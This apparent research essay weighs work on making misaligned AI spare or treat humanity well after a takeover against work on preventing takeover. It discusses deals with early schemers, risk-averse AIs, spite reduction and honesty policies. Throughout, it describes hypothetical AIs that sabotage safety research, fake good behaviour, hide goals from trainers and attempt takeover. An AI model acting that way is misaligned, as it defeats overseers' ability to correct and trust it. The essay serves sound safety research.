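The main objection to both proposals is Soares's claim that slight care is almost as hard to instil as full alignment. If he is right, a method that could provide the fallback would be nearly good enough to align the AI fully, which would make the fallback unnecessary. Finnveden agrees that an AI wouldn't end up with something as complex as human values without highly targeted design. But he thinks "some desire for humans to do well by-their-own-lights" could plausibly be common under some kinds of training. An AI with that desire wouldn't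 need a copy of human values, because it could find out what people want. Soares would reply that there are many ways of giving people what they want, and most would end badly for them.

A fallback can still be useful if it is unreliable. Greenblatt puts the chance that the AI has at least a small motive to spare people at 85%, and he thinks such a motive would be enough for people to survive the AI's industrial expansion about 80% of the time. If better training raised the 85% to 90%, survival would become four percentage points more likely. In a world of 8.2 billion people, that is about 330 million fewer expected deaths if a takeover happens. Soares would dispute the 85%, but his claim about difficulty is mainly a reason not to rely on slight care, and it doesn't rule out making such care somewhat more likely.

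How people treat an AI might also influence it. Finnveden suggests that an AI which has absorbed a sense of justice could be better disposed towards humans if they had taken the welfare of digital minds seriously. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AI systems what they want when this takes few resources, as long as they haven't been caught behaving dangerously and the gift doesn't make them less useful or more ambitious. For instance, an AI might want high scores in training and have little interest in power, and refusing it those scores would needlessly turn it into an opponent. An AI may not feel gratitude as humans do, but this proposal can also work without it, since an AI that already has what it wants has less reason to rebel.

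Finnveden thinks it reasonably likely that an AI would spare humanity as part of a trade with distant civilisations, which suggests also encouraging AI to treat its own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere would choose. Such an AI would have more reason to cooperate with civilisations it could never contact, including any that cared about humans, but it would have to accept some very contested philosophy.

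### When a near miss is worse than indifference

Partial success at giving an AI goals about people's welfare can do harm. *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) describes a "near miss" in which researchers try to give an AI a goal about human-like beings and the conditions that are good for them. A programming mistake or a loophole makes the conditions bad instead, and the AI fills as much of the universe as it can with miserable creatures. An indifferent AI would have killed everyone, but it would not have aimed to create such creatures.

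A reader of the Redwood Research notes imagined a milder case, in which an AI that had learned part of a goal about humans constantly ran crude simulations of people praising its work. The reader guessed that 99% of partly successful attempts would go roughly this way, but admitted the number was made up.

Gloor proposes working first on preventing the worst mistakes, so that any later progress leads away from them. He wrote the report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that aims to prevent vast amounts of future suffering. A utopia requires the right people to build the AI, choose good values, describe them correctly and avoid many technical errors. Avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier, because a much wider range of results would count as success. Gloor calls a measure "fail-safe" if it would reduce the suffering caused by an AI that escapes control.

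One such measure is to give an AI a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than its main goal, that would take over if the main goal failed certain safety checks. People with different values would have to agree on the checks, and the backup would have to take over at the right moment. For developers who have no interest in safety, Gloor suggested "dummy goals" that are easy to program and useful for measuring progress, but would lead to a decent outcome if the AI unexpectedly became superintelligent.

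These ideas assume that programmers can write down an AI's goal. Companies now train their systems and find out afterwards how they behave, which makes it much harder to install a backup. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* adapts the approach to present methods. Flawed training may reward models for cheating, and so make some misaligned motive likely. The paper proposes that developers try to steer the model towards harmless reward-seeking traits and away from a long-term desire for power.

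Gloor's own analysis is a reason for caution, because he thought that AIs whose goals are easy to satisfy might cause more suffering than AIs that always want more. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible loses some whenever it uses resources for anything else. One that only wants to protect a single paperclip, or to keep its reward signal high, could use almost the whole universe to guard against every conceivable danger. For instance, it could simulate the evolution of possible rivals in enough detail for the simulated creatures to suffer. But Gloor also noted that such an AI might be easier to compromise with.

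So the same trait could be good for people now alive and bad for other minds. An easily satisfied AI gives up almost nothing by leaving Earth alone, but also almost nothing by running a trillion unhappy simulations. Gloor was describing AIs that had already taken over, so the spillway proposal partly avoids the problem if its AI never does.

### Training without spite

Removing a hostile motive seems less likely to produce a near miss than adding a kind one, because developers don't have to specify what a good life is. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2023) defines a spiteful agent as one that, at least in some conditions, wants to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake. This includes revenge that the agent values in itself, but not punishment meant only to deter. A spiteful AI might torture people because it wanted to.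 It would also be more willing to fight a ruinous war, since it would value its enemy's losses.

Training could produce spite by accident. If a developer runs many AIs against one another and keeps only the highest scorer, lowering a rival's score works as well as raising one's own, so the process may favour AIs that like doing harm. An AI could also learn spite from human examples, or benefit from a vengeful character that makes rivals back down.

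A tendency towards excessive revenge could survive training if AIs never act on it. AIs might learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal for ever. If none of them betrays another, the punishment never happens, so training never corrects the tendency. As some evidence for this worry, Macé and colleagues cite research suggesting that humans often take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence, though a general wish to do others serious harm is rare.

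Developers could reward AIs for their own results instead of for beating others, replace some purely competitive games with other tasks that teach the same skills, and remove vengeful examples from the data. These changes would be fairly cheap. Whether they would affect a misaligned AI depends on how its goals form:

- If motives that appear early in training harden into the final goal, developers need to predict which motives their methods produce and what becomes of them. An AI that then hides its goal from its trainers might still carry the early influence.
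- If early motives leave no trace, the final goal depends on what the training rewards and on which goals the model learns most easily. A less competitive reward might then reduce spite, unless the model learns to pursue some other goal while pretending to pursue the rewarded one.

Macé and colleagues are not confident that either route would work, but think current knowledge of alignment doesn't rule it out.

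They also consider how reducing spite could backfire. An AI that shares human values may need others to believe it would retaliate, and a hostile AI might offer it worse terms if it seemed too forgiving. They expect this effect to be small because rivals may not know what its developers changed during training, or may not react to it. The work matters most when the AI is misaligned, and in that case people lose little if a rival takes advantage of it. A more practical problem is telling spite from fair punishment in tests, since developers would still want AIs to punish some bad behaviour.

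Even if work to prevent spite in AI succeeded completely, it would not give an AI a reason to feed or shelter people. An AI without spite could still kill everyone through indifference, so this work reduces the chance of outcomes worse than death more than it raises the chance of survival.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

Bargains are mainly meant to prevent a takeover, but they could also matter later. Finnveden describes a situation in which misaligned AIs have escaped human control and have a good chance of winning, but humanity could still fight back. A settlement might then leave both sides better off than a war would, and people could make decent treatment one of its terms.

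Most proposals concern AIs weaker than the one that takes over. In *Making deals with early schemers* (Redwood Research, June 2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris imagine an AI in 2028 that writes all of a company's software. It is misaligned and wants to rule the world, but knows it has no realistic chance. It quietly sabotages some safety research and otherwise does as it is told. Nine months later, the company deploys a more capable misaligned model, which takes over.

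The first AI gains little from that takeover unless its successor happens to share its goals. It could try to give the successor those goals, but it would have to do so in secret, and its own makers failed to give it the goals they wanted even though they could work openly. So the first AI and its makers both have reason to fear the next AI. They could agree that the first AI will reveal its misalignment, stop the sabotage and report security holes in return for resources it can use as it likes, provided it does no harm.

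A made-up example shows how large the gain could be. Suppose humans have a 60% chance of staying in control, the early AI has a 1% chance of getting its way, and the later AI wins otherwise. The early AI's help raises the humans' chance to 90%, and in return they promise it 5% of everything if they stay in control. This deal leaves only the later AI worse off. The humans' expected share of the future rises from 60% to 85.5%, and the early AI's rises from 1% to 4.5%, even if it gives up any other chance of getting its way.

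If an AI values every extra unit of resources equally and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to dissuade it from trying. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) therefore proposes training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the last, so that they prefer a small, likely payment to a gamble on ruling everything.

In its main example, the AI's satisfaction with wealth *w*, in dollars, is

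*u*(*w*) = 1 − e<sup>−0.01*w*</sup>,

which comes very close to its maximum of 1 by about $1,000. Suppose rebellion succeeds with probability *p* and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails, and the AI believes with probability *q* that people will pay what they promise. It prefers to cooperate if the offer is larger than

100 × ln[*q* / (*q* − *p*)] dollars.

If *p* is as large as *q*, no offer is enough.

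| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that people pay, in the AI's view | Smallest offer that works |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | $12 |
| 50% | 90% | $81 |
| 50% | 51% | $393 |
| 95% | 90% | None |

These are total values, so even the $393 is only about ten cents a day if the AI discounts future income by 10% a year. An AI one ten-thousandth as risk-averse would need almost $4 million in the same case, or about $1,000 a day, which could still be much less than its work was worth. Too much risk aversion would also be a problem, because the AI might prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to earning a less certain wage.

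Even a cautious AI would rebel if it were almost sure of victory. Forethought replies that weaker AIs, or the same AI earlier in its training, would be less sure, and that people could pay them to help align later AIs. Cautious AIs might also make fewer clumsy takeover attempts, which would give people less warning. One reply in the discussion of *Risk-averse AIs* was that people might dismiss a failed attempt as one company's isolated mistake, and that the news might never leave the laboratory. Failed attempts could also kill people, which makes them a poor source of warning.

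If such an AI did take over, it would give up almost nothing it values by leaving Earth alone, so a slight concern for people would be more likely to lead it to spare them. The AI would still need to have that concern, and Gloor's worry about easily satisfied AIs would still apply to the rest of the universe.

### Why neither side would trust the other

An AI has good reasons to doubt any offer. Its developers choose what it sees, can erase its memory of a negotiation, and test it constantly with invented situations. If it admits to being misaligned, they can retrain it without giving it anything in return. It can't sue them, because the law doesn't treat it as a person.

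Stastny and colleagues suggest a foundation whose trustees would represent the interests of misaligned AIs without endangering humanity. A company would donate money for a particular AI, which could spend it on a cause it favoured or on computing time to think about its own values. The AI would then have to trust the trustees more than the company. The foundation would hold most of the money until the world was stable and people had better tools to check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

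Finnveden, in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* from August 2025, wants companies to adopt rules about when they lie. They could still give AIs false information about weapons, or fake chances to seize power, but would follow three policies:

- They would never run fake versions of the deals they might one day want to make.
- They would choose a particular string of text and never lie to an AI in its presence. Filters would stop ordinary users from entering it.
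- They would compensate an AI that helped people at its own expense, especially if they had deceived it.

The last policy could work even when an AI can't tell whether an offer is real, because the AI would expect people to compensate it for its losses either way. Finnveden hopes aligned superintelligences could later investigate what happened, so he asks companies to save the models and the relevant records.

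Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns this into rules that a company could adopt. Staff would mark honest statements with special tags and log every authorised use. A compliance officer would review the log and publish a report every quarter, and employees could expose violations without punishment. The promise of compensation is only a statement of intent because the details are missing, and the draft doesn't settle how a company could change the policy. An AI might also suspect that the policy was fake. The reply is that an advanced model could probably tell years of real public discussion from an invented record.

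A reader of *Being honest with AIs* objected that high stakes call for an enforceable contract, since people don't lend even a friend a million dollars on good faith. Compensation would also need an upper limit, because no company could repay an AI for giving up an 80% chance of ruling the world. Both points count against large deals with powerful AIs, but much less against paying small wages to a risk-averse AI. A company could pay those wages every day and so build a record of keeping its word.

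People have at least as much reason to doubt the AI. It can promise to stop sabotaging research, but people may be unable to check for years whether it has, and its other copies may not know about the promise. Stastny and colleagues propose training the AI on documents about the deal so that every copy knows about it. They also think delayed payment gives the AI a stake in a future under human control.

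*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* considers the AI's unverifiable promises an underrated problem. It recommends buying things that people can check at once, such as evidence of misalignment, and paying for them soon. It also explains why a deal could fail even if both sides were honest. A company may have no authority to promise resources that belong to humanity, and a government may disapprove of private negotiations with a dangerous AI. AIs might also progress so fast that they go from too weak to need paying to too strong to accept a deal.

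These problems are worst for the promise people would most want from an AI, which is that it will treat humans well after a takeover. The AI can't prove in advance that it will keep this promise, and nobody could hold it to its word afterwards. People could rely on the promise only if the AI valued keeping promises, or if humans or some other power remained strong enough to punish it for breaking them.

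### Fewer deaths during the takeover

Some people might die in failed takeover attempts, before any AI could choose to spare them. Greenblatt observes in the Redwood Research notes that such deaths are more likely if there are many rogue AIs, because at least one of them is then more likely to benefit from something like a pandemic. Measures that don't prevent an eventual takeover could still reduce these deaths.

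For a pandemic, such measures might include early detection of new diseases, stocks of protective masks, cleaner indoor air and the ability to make vaccines quickly. None of these depends on an AI's goals or on whether it keeps its promises. They would also protect people from natural diseases and human terrorists, so they could save lives even if no AI ever attempted a takeover.

Greenblatt's estimates imply that, in takeovers that leave survivors, the takeover itself kills about 21% of people on average. If better defences halved that share and changed nothing else, expected deaths from a takeover would fall from about half of humanity to about 45%, a difference of roughly half a billion people. If a takeover is 20% likely, the defences would prevent about 100 million expected deaths. These figures are rough, and the assumption that defences could halve the killing is invented and may be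 far too optimistic.

The main objection is that a capable AI would choose a weapon that the defences don't cover. Masks don't help against a nuclear war, and a superintelligence might design a disease that defeats every defence. This objection is strong if the AI is vastly superior to humans. But Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill more people, and defences are more likely to work against them. He adds that an AI might want to avoid mass killing to keep human allies for a time. If a pandemic would kill few people and turn those allies against it, the AI would have less reason to start one.

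Defences of this kind would not stop an AI from boiling the oceans later, so survivors of the takeover would then need it to have some motive for sparing them.

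## Whether that work should compete with preventing takeover

A researcher may be able to help prevent a takeover or to improve how people fare after one, but she can't spend the same year on both. Her choice depends on what a little more effort would achieve in each case:

gain from prevention = (fall in the chance of takeover) × (*G* − *T*)

gain from better treatment = P(takeover) × (rise in *T*)

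*G* is the value of the future if people keep control, and *T* is its average value after a takeover. The result depends heavily on whose interests count towards that value.

### Counting living people

For someone who counts only the lives of people now alive, *G* − *T* is the share of people whom a takeover would kill. Shlegeris puts the chance of takeover at 35%, and the Redwood Research notes estimate that half of humanity would die in one. In a world of 8.2 billion people, lowering the chance of takeover from 35% to 34% saves

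1% × 50% × 8.2 billion = 41 million expected lives.

Raising the share of people who survive a takeover from 50% to 51% saves

35% × 1% × 8.2 billion ≈ 29 million expected lives.

With these inputs, a point of prevention is worth about 1.4 times as much as a point of survival. Other inputs can reverse the order:

| Chance of takeover | Share of people killed | Lives saved by one point less takeover | Lives saved by one point more survival |
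|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 50% | 41 million | 29 million |
| 35% | 90% | 74 million | 29 million |
| 35% | 10% | 8 million | 29 million |
| 5% | 50% | 41 million | 4 million |
| 80% | 50% | 41 million | 66 million |

Lowering the chance of takeover by one percentage point saves more lives than raising survival after a takeover by one point whenever the share of people a takeover would kill is larger than the chance of takeover. Success at either task also makes the other less valuable. If better treatment raised survival from 50% to 60%, each point cut from the chance of takeover would save 33 million lives instead of 41 million.

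The comparison changes if survivors' lives count for less because they are worse. If their lives are half as good as before, lowering the chance of takeover by one percentage point is worth the equivalent of about 62 million lives, while raising the chance of surviving a takeover by one point is worth only about 14 million. But work that made survivors' lives three quarters as good instead of half would be worth about 360 million lives, as much as lowering the chance of takeover by almost six points.

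Nobody has measured how hard it is to gain a point of either kind. On the 35% and 50% figures, someone who counts only lives should choose the work on treatment if she expects it to gain at least 1.4 points of survival in the time it would take to gain one point of prevention.

### Adding the long-term future

Now let *G* be the value of the whole future under human control, and suppose that AI systems would do nothing of value with the universe. Lowering the chance of takeover by one percentage point then gains 1% of *G*. Suppose also that work on treatment could guarantee survivors a billionth of the cosmic endowment, when they would otherwise get nothing. If value is proportional to resources, that work gains 35% of a billionth of *G*. Lowering the chance of takeover by one point is therefore worth about 29 million times as much, and no plausible difference in difficulty could make up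 for a gap that large.

The gap is much smaller if the work also changes what the AI does with everything else. Suppose the work gave an otherwise worthless AI civilisation a 1% chance of being as good as a human one. *T* would rise by 1% of *G*, and the expected gain would be 0.35% of *G*, about a third of the gain from reducing the chance of takeover by one percentage point.

Preventing vast suffering could achieve something similar. If 2% of takeovers led to a future as bad as the human one would be good, and the rest led to a future with no value, halving that 2% would also gain 0.35% of *G*. A longtermist therefore has little reason to work on better shelters for survivors, but may have good reason to work on making AI systems less spiteful.

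*AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI*, a list of research topics, argues that influencing AI systems that people fail to control might matter almost as much as keeping control, or more. For example, an AI from Earth might meet aliens, and if the aliens' values resembled ours, we would want it to treat them well. Developers could also try to give the AI preferences that are easy to satisfy alongside others', which would make conflict less likely. The post's author still guesses that this work is less important than keeping control, but says that guess has historically been "very unstable" and wants more people to study the question.

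A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?*, very probably Greenblatt, suggested that bargains between distant civilisations might leave the universe looking much the same whether humans or AI systems control this part of it, which would seem to make preventing takeover less valuable. The commenter thought alignment would still matter, because our success or failure is tied to the total resources available for such bargains. On this view, people who care mainly about those alive today should worry most about the period before things settle down, when a war between humans and AI systems could kill a great many people.

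### Giving up, and making takeover look acceptable

Another commenter in the same 2023 discussion complained that hoping for rescue by aliens amounted to "giving up", because people who rely on it stake everything on something that hardly depends on what they do now. That is fair criticism of waiting for aliens, but the proposals for better treatment are attempts to change what happens. Finnveden, who sets out many of them for Forethought, says that all his schemes for shaping misaligned AI would be significantly worse than building AI that is aligned and lets people correct it.

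The work might still send the wrong signal. A government that hears safety researchers planning for life under AI rule may conclude that the researchers consider a takeover inevitable. Developers might find it convenient to conclude that a takeover would be tolerable and that they can take more risks. During the Cold War, critics of fallout shelters similarly argued that shelters would make nuclear war look survivable.

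The formula shows roughly how much extra risk would cancel the benefit. Suppose better treatment raises survival after a takeover from 50% to 55%. If the chance of takeover stays at 35%, this saves about 144 million expected lives. If developers become careless and the chance rises to 39%, the gain disappears. For a longtermist who thinks an AI-run future would be worthless, the work does harm if it makes takeover even slightly more likely.

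There seems to be no evidence yet that work of this kind has made any developer less careful. Commercial pressure may be enough to make companies careless, and the belief that many people would survive a takeover can make them less careful even without any research on treatment. Even so, a company could guard against the danger by ignoring the expected benefits of such work when it decides whether a model is safe enough to release. A participant in the 2023 discussion, probably Greenblatt, expected many people to survive but thought it "totally insane to depend on this".

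### Whether anyone could tell that it works

Researchers can't observe how an AI treats people after taking over. They can't test prevention against a real takeover either, but they can at least catch current models trying to sabotage their work or escape supervision.

People also disagree about which traits to aim for. In *Plan B*, a talk he gave while working for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Stastny (2025) said he was very uncertain which properties a misaligned AI should have. Some traits may help with one task and hurt the other. Impatience makes an AI less likely to spare people, but according to the Redwood Research notes, most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely. Much of what an impatient AI wants would lose its value before it had finished taking over, and it would be readier to accept a deal.

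Stastny also suggested several reasons why developers might be able to influence a misaligned AI without being able to align it completely, which Soares doubts:

- An AI may behave well in training only because this serves some hidden long-term goal. Many different goals would have the same effect, so training may leave some room to influence which of them the AI ends up with.
- The parts of the model that fake good behaviour probably overlap with the parts that pursue its real goals. Training that changes the former could then change some of the latter.
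- Some goals are compatible. If an AI wants paperclips and somebody else wants red things, it can make red paperclips.
- Lying about every preference is risky when researchers are looking for lies. An AI might lie only about the preferences that matter most to it and leave the rest open to training.

These are reasons to run experiments, and Stastny presented them that way. They make it plausible that developers could change an AI's minor preferences while failing to change its main one. But they don't show that the changes would last after a takeover, which is when people would need them.

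The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) treats the danger of making things worse as a separate research topic. The center's staff are developing ways to judge whether their own proposals would reduce or increase suffering, and under what conditions anyone could safely adopt them. This is sensible, but it means the group that has worked on this longest is not yet sure when its proposals would help.

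### The same people and the same funders

Any researcher who works on treatment could probably do other AI safety work instead. People may be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it says there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

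The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page lists nine staff, six of them researchers, and four research affiliates. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, some 600 of them on technical research. If all nine staff moved to preventing takeover, they would add less than 1% to the 1,100. But the move could help more than such a small increase normally would if the few people suited to the Center's work are also unusually good at alignment.

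People do move between the two. According to the center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), one of its researchers has been on sabbatical with another organisation's alignment team since May and may stay there. The center blames its "very limited capacity" for slow progress on safe Pareto improvements, which are ways of bargaining that leave every party at least as well off as the usual way would. An AI might adopt a harmless extra goal, so that anyone threatening it would target that goal instead of something people care about. In August the center ran a four-week course on the subject for people from fields such as economics, philosophy and physics, with no expertise required. If some of them would never have worked on alignment, recruiting those people takes nothing away from prevention.

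The amounts of money are just as unequal. In late 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk was trying to raise $400,000 to reach its target budget for 2026. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million, 400 times as much, for one new alignment organisation, Resolution. The $400,000 is only part of the center's budget, and other groups also do such work. Forethought and Redwood Research have published several of the main proposals. Redwood may receive more than $70 million over two years, but it mainly does other kinds of safety research.

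Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, works on the neighbouring subjects of conflict between AI systems, misuse of AI and the welfare of AI systems. It gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* page. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) reports that it plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, including grants for animal welfare and other causes. Funders don't seem to report separately what they spend on life after a takeover, so nobody can say exactly how neglected that work is. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists both Macroscopic Ventures and Coefficient Giving as donors on its *Transparency* page, so the work depends partly on the same funders as prevention.

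Neglect matters because the first few researchers on a problem can usually achieve more than the thousandth. Suppose prevention gets 100 times as much money as work on treatment, and each doubling of the prevention budget lowers the chance of takeover by one percentage point. An extra dollar for treatment would then save as many lives as one for prevention if each doubling of the treatment budget raised survival by only about 0.014 points. These assumptions are invented, and a problem can also be neglected because little can be done about it. A hundredfold difference in funding also wouldn't matter to a longtermist for whom prevention is 29 million times as valuable.

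### When the work also prevents takeover

Some research on the worst outcomes after a takeover doesn't have to compete with preventing one, because it also produces tools for ordinary alignment. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies malicious "personas", the characters that models sometimes adopt after training on examples of bad behaviour, because it fears that a malicious AI would cause vast suffering. This work led its researchers to help develop inoculation prompting. During training, developers explicitly ask the model for the bad behaviour it is about to learn, so that it is less likely to show that behaviour when nobody asks. Anthropic found that the technique can stop models that learn to cheat on their tasks from becoming more broadly misaligned.

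Finnveden's proposed research on AI personalities could also help with alignment. He thinks the chance to influence traits other than corrigibility makes the research perhaps three times as exciting as it would otherwise be, but not a hundred times.

For someone who counts only living people, a project that raises humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point and also lowers the chance of takeover by 0.3 points saves as many lives as a project that lowers the chance of takeover by a full point. A longtermist might count only the reduction in takeover risk, and would then prefer the second project unless the first was much easier. Researchers who want longtermists' support should therefore say how much of the expected benefit comes from preventing takeover and how much from helping people survive one.

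### Who has reason to pay for it

People who think a takeover is likely have the most obvious reason to fund work on making AI treat humanity better afterward, because the value of that work is proportional to the probability of a takeover. But many of those most convinced that AI will take over, including Yudkowsky and Soares, also think that hardly anything could make it spare humanity. They can reject the work because they expect it to fail, even though success would save a huge number of lives. The work should therefore appeal most to people who think that a takeover is likely but that humanity's fate afterward could still be changed.

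Donors who care mainly about people alive today have a good case for funding some of this work even if takeover is less likely. At a 5% chance of takeover, each percentage point added to humanity's chance of surviving one would still save four million lives in expectation. These donors could reasonably start with defences against pandemics.

The case for this work is strongest for people who put preventing suffering first. Suppose that AI rule would contain twice as much suffering as human rule. If a takeover is 35% likely, cutting the suffering under AI rule by about 1.4% would do as much good as lowering the chance of takeover by one percentage point. If both futures would contain equal suffering, only the first of these two approaches would reduce it.
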